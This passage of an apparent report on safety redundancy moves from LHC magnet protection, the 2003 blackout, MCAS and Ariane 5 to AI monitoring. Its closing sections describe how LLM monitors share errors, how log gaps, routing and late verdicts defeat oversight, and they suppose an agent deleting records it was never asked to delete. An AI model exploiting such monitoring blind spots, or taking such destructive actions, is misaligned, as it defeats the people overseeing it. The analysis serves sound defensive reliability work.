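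Guaglio says the second line was added to reduce false alarms. The system stops the beam when a link fails, so a dead laser on a single line would interrupt the physics programme without endangering a magnet. The second laser therefore mainly saves beam time. The tripled electronics use voting to reduce both false alarms and the danger to magnets.

The single parts are in the detectors and tunnel electronics, which account for about 96% of the monitoring system's remaining predicted risk of dangerous failure. Filippini and colleagues put the chance of such a failure at 0.00144 per year for this stage and 0.00006 per year for the surface electronics. They don't separate the tunnel's single parts from its tripled ones, so their figures don't show how much of the risk comes from the analogue circuit.

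This shows that failure rates were only one consideration in CERN's choice of which stages to duplicate. It also mattered whether a stage could be duplicated at all, and whether its failure would stop the beam or leave it unprotected. The weakest parts of a system after duplication are often the ones that nobody could duplicate, so their weakness doesn't mean CERN duplicated the wrong stages.

### Can a neighbouring monitor replace a dead one?

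The plan placed six monitors around each quadrupole, a magnet that focuses the beam, with three for each beam. Guaglio explains that losses are most likely at the beginning, middle and end of the six-metre region, and that three monitors are enough to cover it. Each was meant to cover a different part of the region rather than duplicate the others, but a particle shower is one to two metres wide, so neighbouring monitors may detect the same loss.

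Filippini and colleagues calculated that if only one monitor detects each loss, the whole protection system has a 0.00023 chance per year of failing to remove the beam when it should. If a second monitor always detects the loss too, the chance falls to 0.0000097, about 24 times lower. Most changes to the wiring could not lower the chance this much, and the reduction depends on where the protons hit.

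Operating experience was closer to the favourable case, at least for the losses of around a millisecond that occur when dust particles fall into the beam. Holzer and colleagues reported in 2011 that each dust loss that led to a beam dump had registered on more than six local monitors, with at least three close to their limits. Monitors at the narrowest points of the ring also detected these losses.

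If the monitor with the strongest signal were dead, a neighbour reading only close to the limit might not respond until the loss grew. There is often room for that growth. For a 10-millisecond loss at full energy, Guaglio puts the damage level at about 1,000 times the quench level, so a late response might allow a magnet to quench but still prevent its destruction. For a loss that grows within a few laps, even a short delay could be too long. The dust events also provide little evidence about losses concentrated on one spot, so neighbouring monitors are useful backups but not guaranteed ones.

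### Missed dumps and false dumps

A missed dump leaves a dangerous loss unchecked, and a false dump removes a beam that was doing no harm. Holzer and colleagues compared the requirements for the beam-loss monitors with predictions and early experience:

| | Requirement | Prediction | 2010 | 2011, to early June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of missing a dangerous loss | Below 0.001 | 0.0005 | No known miss | No known miss |
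| False dumps per year | Below 20 | 10 to 17 | 3 | 3 |

The three false dumps in 2010 correspond to 7 to 14 in a year of standard operation, so the prediction for false dumps was about right. The record of missed dumps is much less informative. The monitors had triggered 80 emergency dumps in a year and a half, but a system that misses one dangerous loss every 2,000 years would almost certainly miss none in that time, and so would a system ten times worse. The prediction for missed losses is cautious in one respect, since it assumes 100 dangerous losses a year that only one monitor can detect.

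Filippini and colleagues predicted about 41 false dumps a year for the whole protection system, enough to end roughly one run in ten. The monitors accounted for 17 of these. Each of the 3,500 monitors in the model would cause a false dump only about once in 200 years of operation, but any one of them can stop the beam.

They illustrate the trade-off with an imaginary part that fails once in 1,000 hours. Adding a second part, along with surveillance that catches 90% of failures and a full check every 10 hours, reduces the dangerous failure rate about a thousandfold. But the surveillance works by stopping the process. If it stops for a fault in either part, the two parts together cause about 1.8 stops per 1,000 hours.

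A duplicate can also reduce false dumps if either copy is enough to keep the machine running. Filippini and colleagues identified power supplies for the protection electronics as the main cause of false dumps. Doubling them in the quench protection system would cut its false dumps from 16 to 8 a year.

By Guaglio's figures, a false dump loses about 3 hours of beam time and replacing a damaged magnet loses about 720. Ten to 17 false dumps a year therefore lose 30 to 51 hours, while a 0.0005 chance of damaging a magnet loses an average of 22 minutes. These figures suggest that the designers made the system safer than beam time alone would justify, but the calculation covers only one damaged magnet, and Holzer and colleagues warn that a failure of the protection could destroy the entire LHC.

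One fault in early operation showed the risk of an alarmed single link described in earlier sections. Someone cut a power cable on the surface, and internal monitoring detected the fault, but nothing withdrew the beam permit. Only the regular system test would have done so. CERN immediately added the fault to a software interlock and later to the hardware interlock. The repair follows the rule in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) that a mild detected failure should alert the user, while a dangerous one should bring the system to a safe state.

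### When several functions can break the same chain

The LHC has many protection functions, and some back each other up only in certain situations. Todd and Kwiatkowski describe how engineers can set a requirement for each function. The engineers begin with a hazard chain, the sequence of events that leads from an initial failure to damage. They record how long each part takes and rate the chain's risk from 1 to 4, based on probability and impact. Level 1 is acceptable, so a chain at level 3 needs a reduction of two levels, and one at level 4 needs three.

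If several functions can interrupt the chain, they share the required reduction, and each function's share is its protection integrity level. A function in several chains has to meet the strictest of their requirements.

In Todd and Kwiatkowski's example, a failure of the system that steers the beam has a risk of 3. Three functions can prevent the damage, and together they must provide two levels of reduction. One of them, which extracts the energy from the magnet circuits, is also the only function that can interrupt a second chain, a magnet quench with a risk of 4. It therefore needs protection integrity level 3, even though two other functions back it up in the first chain.

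Counting functions can be misleading for another reason. Todd and Kwiatkowski also examine a magnet circuit with four protection functions by asking what happens if each one fails:

| Function | Consequence if it fails | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down neighbouring circuits | Low probability of damage to a few magnets | 1 |
| Switch off the power supply | High probability of damage to many magnets | 3 |
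| Spread the heat through the coil | Medium probability of damage to some magnets | 2 |
| Extract the stored energy | High probability of damage to many magnets | 3 |

Four functions act on the same chain, but two of them are rated nearly as critical as they would be alone. The power supply must stop adding energy and the circuit must release what it already holds, so neither function can replace the other. The ratings are expert judgements in a worked example, and the method includes no formula for dividing a reduction among functions. Such a division makes sense only if the functions don't fail together.

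Filippini and colleagues' results also depend on the hazard. They assumed that 15% of dumps would result from fast losses, which only the beam-loss monitors can detect. Multiplying that share by the monitors' failure probability of 0.0015 gives 0.000225, almost the entire risk of 0.00023 for the protection system. In a talk the same year, Filippini (2005) raised the assumed share of fast losses to 45%, which tripled the risk and lowered the system from SIL 3 to SIL 2 with no change to the hardware.

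Redundancy is therefore a property of the barriers, and the risk also depends on which events those barriers have to stop. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a review of safety at the LHC and its experiments, argues that safety can't generally be reduced to separate limits on a few measurements, because redundancy, dependencies between systems, human actions and the machine's history can all matter. Sakharov also wants engineers to consider how the machine moves from one state to another. For instance, operators can set the interlock to ignore some monitors while the beam is too weak to cause damage, but the same gap in protection would be unacceptable at full intensity.

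The beam-loss monitors could not have stopped the LHC's worst accident, in September 2008, when an electrical connection between magnets failed during tests without beam. The resulting arc released several tonnes of helium, and 53 magnets needed repair. Sakharov notes that the helium flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Todd and Kwiatkowski recommend checking every activation of the protection system against the catalogue of known hazard chains, and repeating the risk analysis whenever a new chain is found.

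## How can the alarm or the second channel fail as well?

The calculation that favoured an alarmed single link assumed that the alarm usually works and that somebody acts on it. The case for a duplicate assumes that the two copies usually fail separately. Accident investigators have found these assumptions wrong. An alarm can be broken without anyone knowing, or it can reach people who don't act on it. A duplicate can have the same defect as the original, or it can inherit the original's fault when it takes over.

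### A control room without alarms

The blackout of August 14, 2003 cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). It began in northern Ohio, in the network of the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators relied on alarm software to alert them to problems with power lines and other important equipment. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructed how the operators lost the alarms.

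| Time | Event | What the operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Nothing unusual |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over | Nobody tells them |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | Nobody tells them |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line trips, and the network can no longer withstand certain further losses | No alarm |
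| 15:08 | IT staff restart the first server, but the alarm software is still frozen | Nobody tells them |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms aren't working | The alarms are out |
| 15:46 | It may already be too late to prevent the blackout | The network is in danger |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts the uncontrollable cascade | |

FirstEnergy's analysis suggested that the software had stalled while processing an alarm. New data then piled up until the buffers overflowed. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies. In the control room, the most direct sign of trouble was the absence of alarms, which is also what operators see when nothing is wrong.

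One operator's log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms. The investigators couldn't tell whether the operator wrote it then or later, and found no sign that the operator had mentioned the problem to colleagues.

FirstEnergy had no alarm to show that the alarm software had failed, although the Task Force notes that such an alarm is possible. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the displays by hand, which is slow but might have revealed the tripped lines. Instead, they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. When the neighbouring utility phoned, the operator dismissed the information as wrong or irrelevant.

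Checking that the alarm software is running would not have been enough. When the IT staff restarted the server at 15:08, the startup diagnostics confirmed that all the expected processes were running, but the software still produced no alarms. A better check feeds an artificial fault into the software every few minutes and sounds a separate alarm if the software doesn't respond with an alarm of its own.

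Grid operators still run into this problem. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), from PJM, which coordinates part of the US grid, describes a degraded network connection that carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but weren't transmitting data.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

FirstEnergy's computers automatically paged the IT staff when remote terminals failed, and again after each server failure. The first page went out around 14:20, about 45 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped. The IT staff began working on the servers and would have known that losing both meant losing the alarms, but the Task Force found no sign that they told the operators.

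These server failures formally count as detected, but the warning went to the technicians who could repair the computers, not to the operators who ran the power network. The operators needed it at least as much as the technicians did, because they had to change how they worked.

The Midwest ISO, which coordinated the grid across the region, was also supposed to be watching. It received alarms about FirstEnergy's tripped circuit breakers, but its staff missed them. Each alarm named only the breaker, so the staff had to look up which line it belonged to.

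The Midwest ISO also had software that estimated the state of the whole network and tested what would happen if another line failed. That afternoon, an analyst switched off its automatic five-minute schedule to fix a problem, forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. The software then failed again because it lacked the correct status of a line in southern Ohio. It was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

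People may also put off acting on a warning if the system still works. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a grid control system in which a satellite-synchronised clock had failed and nobody replaced it, leaving a single point of failure. When a failed clock was eventually replaced, an error in the network's time settings led to a loss of monitoring and control.

Working alarms might not have prevented the 2003 blackout. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, which set reliability rules for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and attributes the blackout to people's decisions and failures to act. By 15:46 the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and nobody attempted it. The operators had little training for such an emergency, and FirstEnergy did not routinely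 study what a further loss would do to its network. Working alarms would have given the operators about 40 minutes to act after the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped, instead of the roughly four minutes they had.

### An alert that never worked

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight JT610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle.

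The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one of them. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, that sensor was a replacement that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and MCAS acted on its false readings (Aviation Safety Network reproduces the report's contributing factors).

The AOA DISAGREE alert should have shown that the two sensors gave different angles. Boeing had not enabled it correctly during development, so it did not appear while the aircraft flew with the bad sensor. The crew therefore couldn't report the alert, and the maintenance staff lacked a clue that could have led them to the sensor.

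As designed, this was an alarmed single link, and the aircraft carried the hardware to detect the fault. Without the alert, the design lost the main benefit of such an alarm, which is the chance to repair the link before its failure matters. The alert might not have saved the aircraft once MCAS was pushing the nose down, because it would have shown that two sensors disagreed but not which one was wrong, and the flight manuals did not explain MCAS to the crew.

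Alarms need proof tests, just as gas valves do. In this case, a simple test that fed two different angles into the system and checked whether the warning appeared would have exposed the mistake.

The KNKT also could not determine whether the installation test of the replacement sensor had been done properly. The reliability formulas assume perfect repairs, but here a repair introduced the fault.

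The danger in this case came from a spurious action, and Boeing changed the software so that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree. Under this two-of-two rule, losing either sensor disables MCAS. The system can also respond only once to a false angle, and the pilot can always override it with the control column. A two-of-two rule makes sense where a false activation is more dangerous than a missed one, but it would be a poor rule for a gas valve.

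### A backup that took over the fault

When FirstEnergy's first server failed, the backup automatically took over its programs, as designed. But the alarm software was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. As far as the investigators could tell, there was nothing wrong with the second computer.

When both servers failed, the effects of one stalled program spread beyond the alarms to functions that had been working. Operators' screens sometimes took as long as 59 seconds to refresh, instead of the usual one to three. Charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement.

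A backup that starts from a clean state avoids inheriting the fault, but it may lose recent data and takes time to start. FirstEnergy learned that evening that only a "cold reboot" of the whole system would have fixed the alarms. IT staff and operators had discussed one at 15:42 and decided against it. It would have been a much easier choice an hour earlier, but by 15:42 the network was already in a precarious condition, and the operators would have had even less information until the restart finished.

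The handover between two copies can also fail. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a "half failed" pair of network devices that did not fully switch from one firewall to the other. The screens froze, and the company lost its monitoring for more than 30 minutes until it moved to a backup control centre. In another of PJM's cases, two servers lost contact with each other and both acted as the primary. Their databases diverged, and staff had to restart the system from scratch.

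A single-failure analysis should include the equipment that decides which copy is active, and the case in which the first copy is still running but not working properly.

### Duplicates with a shared defect

Paul Rubel of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reviewed about two dozen cases of shared failure, mostly from nuclear reactors, in *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle* (1976). In one, pieces of fish clogged the cooling passages of emergency engines. In another, three emergency generators failed to take up the load because a poorly heated engine room had made their speed controls sluggish.

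The cold generators are the more worrying example because extreme cold also makes a plant more likely to lose its outside power supply, so the generators were most likely to fail just when the plant needed them. Elizondo de la Garza (2000), in *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, finds the same pattern in the equipment that protects power lines. A defect stays unnoticed for years, then causes damage when a fault elsewhere has already stressed the network.

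Rubel concluded that a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can make a system fail, would have done little to reveal most of these causes. Many were fairly obvious once someone looked at the actual engine room or cooling water.

Software can share a defect more completely than any set of generators. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two inertial reference units, which measured its position and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, the report of the official inquiry, explains how the rocket lost both:

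1. A piece of software left over from the older Ariane 4 kept running after lift-off, although it served a purpose only before launch.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one of the calculated values grew larger than expected.
3. The software tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value did not fit, and the software raised an error.
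4. The specification called for the unit to shut down after any such error, so it did.
5. The main computer could not switch to the backup, because that unit had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier.
6. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer misread as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

Shutting down after an error is sensible if errors come from random hardware faults, because a healthy backup can then take over. Lions and his colleagues blame a culture in the Ariane programme that considered only such faults. In this case, the shutdown response switched off two units with sound hardware. A rocket in flight has no safe state, and Lions and his colleagues suggest that the units could have carried on with their best estimates.

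The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed the values could never grow too large. Nobody had tested the unit with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have revealed the problem before launch. In the full flight simulations, other software replaced the two units.

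### Why identical copies of software add little

Two copies of a gas detector age and corrode at different rates, so one will probably outlast the other. Software doesn't wear out, and all its copies have the same flaws. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) concludes that running identical software on identical inputs gives no protection against faults in that software. A second copy still helps if one computer breaks down, but the beta in the earlier formula is effectively 100% for a software defect triggered by a shared input.

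Redundant computers have failed together in several other cases. A flight server at NATS, the British air traffic control provider, shut down because of a hidden fault, and the standby server, which ran the same software, shut down too. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed at almost the same time as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway.

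The A330's software had run on more than 8.7 million flights without a similar fault on record. That is strong evidence that the fault is rare, but it doesn't show that the second and third computers add protection, since all three failed when the fault appeared. The brakes that the crew applied by hand were a better backup because they didn't depend on those computers.

Copies can also share a defect in other software running alongside them. NERC's *EMS Server Resource Deadlock* (2022) describes an antivirus program that froze a utility's grid control servers. The test servers had not shown the fault because they read and wrote far fewer files.

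Giving each copy slightly different inputs helps somewhat. Two sensors in different places rarely produce exactly the same number, so a fault that only one precise value triggers may affect only one copy. But both sensors measure much the same situation. On Ariane 5, both units sensed the same acceleration and reached the same limit a fraction of a second apart.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

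The next idea is to have different teams write the copies. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students each write a program to the same requirements. Once every program had passed its acceptance tests, they ran all 27 on a million more test cases.

Pairs of programs failed on the same case too often for independent failure to be a credible explanation. The students had worked separately but made mistakes in the same places.

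*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) draws on earlier models that explain why two programs may fail on the same demand. Some demands are harder than others. If one program fails on a demand, it is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which hard demands each program gets wrong, both fail on 1 in 100 hard demands, or 1 in 10,000 of all demands. That is a tenth of one program's failure rate, but 100 times the 1 in a million expected if their failures were independent across all demands.

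The experiment is therefore a reason not to multiply the programs' failure rates, but a second program can still help. Littlewood and Rushby point out that separately designed software has a good record in Airbus flight controls, and that Knight and Leveson's results show a considerable benefit on average. However, we can't tell from an average how much a particular pair of programs will gain.

Ashmore and colleagues add that students wrote the 27 programs, so the result may not apply to aircraft software developed under a strict process. They also describe a 2006 study by van der Meulen and Revilla of more than 36,000 programs from a website that sets programming problems. Using different programming languages made the mistakes more varied, but a second version helped less as the individual versions became more reliable.

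### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby propose avoiding the problem by pairing a complex channel with one so simple that it might contain no faults.

Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor on their own. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It only had to meet a target of at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

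Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let pB be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then:

**Probability of failure on demand ≤ pA × pB**

The system works if A works or if B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Under that assumption, the chance that the system fails is the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.

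We can multiply these two chances because whether B has any fault does not change from one demand to the next. If A fails on a demand, that demand was probably a hard one. A hard demand doesn't make B more likely to be imperfect. It does make an imperfect B more likely to fail too, but the proof already allows for that.

Engineers cannot find the probability that two complex channels both fail just by multiplying the channels' failure probabilities. They must also add a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both channels, and they rarely know its value.

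If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. But the 1 in 100 chance, pB, is a judgement that assessors base on evidence such as mathematical proofs and tests without failures. A single failure in testing disproves the claim that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby then want the whole channel replaced.

Both channels may also depend on the same sensor or the same mistaken requirement. The paper adds a separate allowance for this, C, which makes the limit roughly C + pA × pB. It suggests 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the limit in the example to 2 in 100,000. Cutting the chance that B is imperfect from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower the limit only to 1.1 in 100,000, so further effort might be better spent on the shared requirements.

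In the boiler room, channel B could be a spring-loaded valve that closes when gas flows faster than the boiler can burn it. It has no software, and an engineer can examine every part. But it would respond to a broken pipe but not a slow leak, so the owner could use the formula only for broken pipes. The formula also leaves out worn springs and other hardware failures, so the valve would still need regular tests.

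### Two language models as monitors

Companies can use one language model to monitor another, and may add a second monitor in case the first misses something. How much the second monitor helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to err alike. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

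The results are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, but they don't measure the chance that a second monitor will miss what the first one missed. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and a monitor that sorts cases into harmful and harmless has only one way to be wrong about a harmful case. The questions also weren't monitoring tasks, and current models are newer than those in the study.

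That number is the share of the first monitor's misses that the second monitor also misses. Suppose each misses 100 of 1,000 harmful cases. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about 10. If the second monitor missed half of what the first one missed, both would miss 50. The second monitor would still halve the misses, but five times as many harmful cases would get through as a company expected if it had assumed independence. If either monitor can raise the alarm, the second also adds false alarms.

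Choosing a monitor from a different company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the two monitors will miss different cases. Better scores for each monitor also don't show that the pair has improved as much. If both learn to catch the easy cases, most of the remaining misses may be cases that are hard for both. Van der Meulen and Revilla found a similar pattern in conventional programs.

A team can measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same known harmful cases and counting those that both miss. The result holds only for cases like those tested. Littlewood and Rushby's limit doesn't help with two language models, because nobody can credibly claim that either is perfect. It might help with a language model and a very simple rule, such as blocking every connection to an address outside an approved list, but only for harms that require such a connection.

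## What links make up an AI monitoring stack, and how do they fail?

A language model that monitors another is one link in a chain. Other links have to send it the monitored model's behaviour, and a person or an automated system has to act on its verdict. The chain matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or open web pages. Each use of a tool is called a tool call.

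*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware to cooperation between agents, with monitoring as its own layer. It lists that layer's typical failures as silent failure, undetected drift (gradual change that nobody notices) and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many alerts. Splitting the monitoring layer into its parts helps show where these failures begin.

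### From the agent's action to the stop command

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its customer database. The safety function is to stop the agent before it permanently deletes records that nobody asked it to delete. The monitoring chain has seven links:

| Link | What it does | A failure that removes the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Records the agent's instructions, its written reasoning and its tool calls | Someone adds a new tool without any recording code |
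| Transport and log store | Carries the records to a database and keeps them | The upload program hangs, and records disappear |
| Monitor | Scores the records, using fixed rules, a trained classifier or a second language model | The monitor reads the wrong folder and finds nothing |
| Alert threshold | Determines which scores lead to an alert | An engineer raises the limit during a test and forgets to lower it |
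| Alert routing | Sends the alert to a person or a program | The message goes to a team that no longer exists |
| Human reviewer | Decides whether the alert is real and what to do | A reviewer with 300 waiting alerts approves them unread |
| Stop command | Blocks the tool call, pauses the agent or withdraws its access | The command stops one copy of the agent while others carry on |

An AI monitor may depend on the log, whereas the gas valve in the boiler room could close without it. If the monitor reads from the log store, the log is part of the main chain, and a lost record has the same effect as a failed gas detector. If the monitor instead receives each tool call directly from the program that runs the agent, it can still block a deletion while the log is down.

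### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Some monitors hold a tool call until they have checked it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the "auto-review" mode of its coding tool Codex, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, describes LivePlan, which compares the agent's actions with a planned workflow and blocks the next action if the agent is stuck in a loop or skipping a phase without permission.

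Other monitors work in parallel with the agent. *Cadence* points out that this saves time, but that a serious mistake may become irreversible before the monitor finishes. For instance, if a review takes 20 seconds and the agent makes a tool call every 4 seconds, the agent will have made five more calls by the time the verdict on the first arrives.

A monitor can also run after the whole task is over. The one in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) analyses an agent system's records for documents where quality was unusually low or resource use unusually high. Because it is outside the system's critical path, it cannot delay or stop the agent.

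A late verdict can still prevent harm if it arrives before the damage becomes permanent. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, an alert an hour after the deletion leaves plenty of time to restore them, but if the deletion is final, only a blocking check can prevent the loss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human checkpoints: a person who checks a change after deployment has made it permanent can only record what happened.

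People mostly check an agent's work after it finishes. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work. They tended to assign small, simple tasks and relied on reviewing the finished output. That is reasonable for code that still has to pass a review, but it doesn't protect against a tool call that takes effect immediately.

### Records that never arrive

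In September 2024, Microsoft lost some of the security logs that its cloud customers use to spot intruders. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the trouble began late on September 2 because a fix for a bug in the log collection service had triggered a second bug in an internal "monitoring agent", an ordinary program that uploads log data. The customers' services kept running, so there was no outage to alert them to the problem.

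Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* reports that Microsoft noticed the problem on September 5 and began periodically restarting the affected programs and servers, but that log collection stayed unreliable until September 19. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it fixed the problem by rolling back a service change. The affected products included Sentinel and Defender for Cloud, which customers use to detect attacks.

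Microsoft noticed the problem after only about 3 of the 17 days. Even an instant alarm would have left two weeks of patchy logs, because the repair took so long. Repairing a log link also doesn't restore the lost records. A repaired gas detector can sense gas that is still in the room, but a monitor that reads a log after the link is repaired can't detect events whose records were lost.

A log can also be incomplete while everything seems to work. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not produce log entries, although Microsoft's documentation listed such changes as logged. An alarm that checks whether records are still arriving can't detect this, because other records keep coming. To find such gaps, someone has to make each type of change on purpose and look for the entry.

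### Ten silent failures of one observer

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) records a monitor's own failures in unusual detail. Wu, an independent researcher, runs an agent system that collects material and sends out digests and analyses. In an earlier study of the system, a person reading the finished texts found about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests passed. Wu therefore built an "observer" to take over part of that reading.

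The observer runs once a day. Five fixed rules search the texts for signs of known problems, such as an error code that the system presented as news. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. The program discards any quotation it can't find in the text.

During development, the observer had ten silent failures of its own:

| What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
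|---|---|---|
| The observer looked in the wrong place, scanned three disabled jobs and recorded success | 5 days | An odd remark in its output led a person to trace the data |
| It read only the start of a healthy text and reported that the text was cut off | One report | A person checked the text |
| Preview runs saved their scores in the real record | Until an audit | Code audit |
| Automated tests added invented failures to the real record | About 2 months | Wu examined the data before activating the observer's alerts |
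| The setting that activates the alerts never reached the observer | Since installation | Wu checked the switch before using it |
| Findings arrived too late to affect the quality score, though the report stated that they counted | 1 day | Code audit on the first day of active use |
| 90% confidence that a text was fine appeared as 90% confidence that it was faulty | Found before it affected any data | The same audit |
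| If saving the report failed, the program would still record "ok" | Since installation | A related audit |
| A rule twice reported a fault in a mechanism that was working | It would have recurred daily | A person questioned the report, both times |
| The observer didn't recognise several failure codes, so a day of total failure would have counted as normal | Since the codes came into use | Code audit |

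Code audits found five of these ten failures, checks before activation found two, and people who doubted the observer's output found three. The observer's ordinary operation revealed none of them, although its output gave the first clue in one case. Two were false accusations, and most of the others could have hidden a real problem or distorted the evidence about the observer's performance.

Later audits found similar faults in other checks on the same system. A program that verified the audit log returned "ok" even if someone had deleted the whole log. An alert for the complete loss of the language model searched for a message that the monitored program had never written, and it had passed its test because the test supplied an invented message. Over about five months, two jobs saved 327 notes without their contents and received a success message each time, until someone noticed that a count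 that should have been positive was zero.

Redundant channels also caused problems. When one of two delivery channels was down for eight hours, the software reported that every delivery had failed, even though the other channel had delivered everything. This error caused false critical alerts and duplicate messages.

Wu tests the observer's rules by disabling one at a time and checking that the observer then misses the past incident that rule should catch. All six test cases passed, so each rule is needed to catch its incident. But the rules caught none of four new kinds of false text, and 16 of the 24 past incidents had left nothing in the texts for the observer to find. The observer raised no alerts in its first 12 recorded days of active use. Wu rightly doesn't count this as success, because a broken observer would also have raised none.

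These figures come from one small system, so they can't show how often monitors fail elsewhere. The person who built the observer also judged it, with help from an AI model that co-wrote the code and drafted the paper. The count of ten may also be low, because the first draft listed only eight and Wu found the other two by comparing that draft with the record of code changes.

### Alerts that nobody set up or received

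*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts the failures of AI systems into six classes. The operational class includes two failures that the observer's log barely covers. In one, nobody has set up an alert for a particular problem. In the other, the alert fires but reaches the wrong team or no team. An alarm on the monitor's health would reveal neither, because the monitor itself works.

Bajaj's six examples in this class are synthetic, based on anonymised company experience. In one, an AI system starts writing longer answers, which take up storage and slow the service. No alert covers answer length, so the team finds out three weeks later from a backlog of support requests. Real failures of both kinds occurred in the 2003 blackout, when nothing monitored FirstEnergy's alarm software and pages never reached its operators.

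Of the 36 real incidents in the collection, 19 (53%) were silent: no alert fired, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures, such as a crashed server, and 720 hours for failures of the evaluation itself. That fits the distinction between outages and misses, but the numbers are weak evidence about AI agents because the collection relies on court cases, regulatory filings and other public reports, and includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which is not a language model. The paper also has some careless errors. Its abstract calls operational failures entirely silent, while the main text describes their detection as delayed, and its reference list gives the identifier of Wu's earlier study to a different paper.

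An alert that reaches the right person can still fail if that person can't decide quickly or lacks the authority to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that each message include the outcome at stake, a question the reviewer can answer in one line, the options, a recommended choice, and the reason the system can't decide by itself. The person responsible must be able to reject the work, ask for evidence, narrow the task or let the agent resume.

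A monitor can also fail by raising more alerts than people can review. Suppose it reads a million agent runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. At half an hour each, the 1,000 false alarms would take 500 hours to review, which is a day's work for more than 60 people. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for a European think tank, Küsters similarly distinguishes detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record from raising usable alerts across millions of them.

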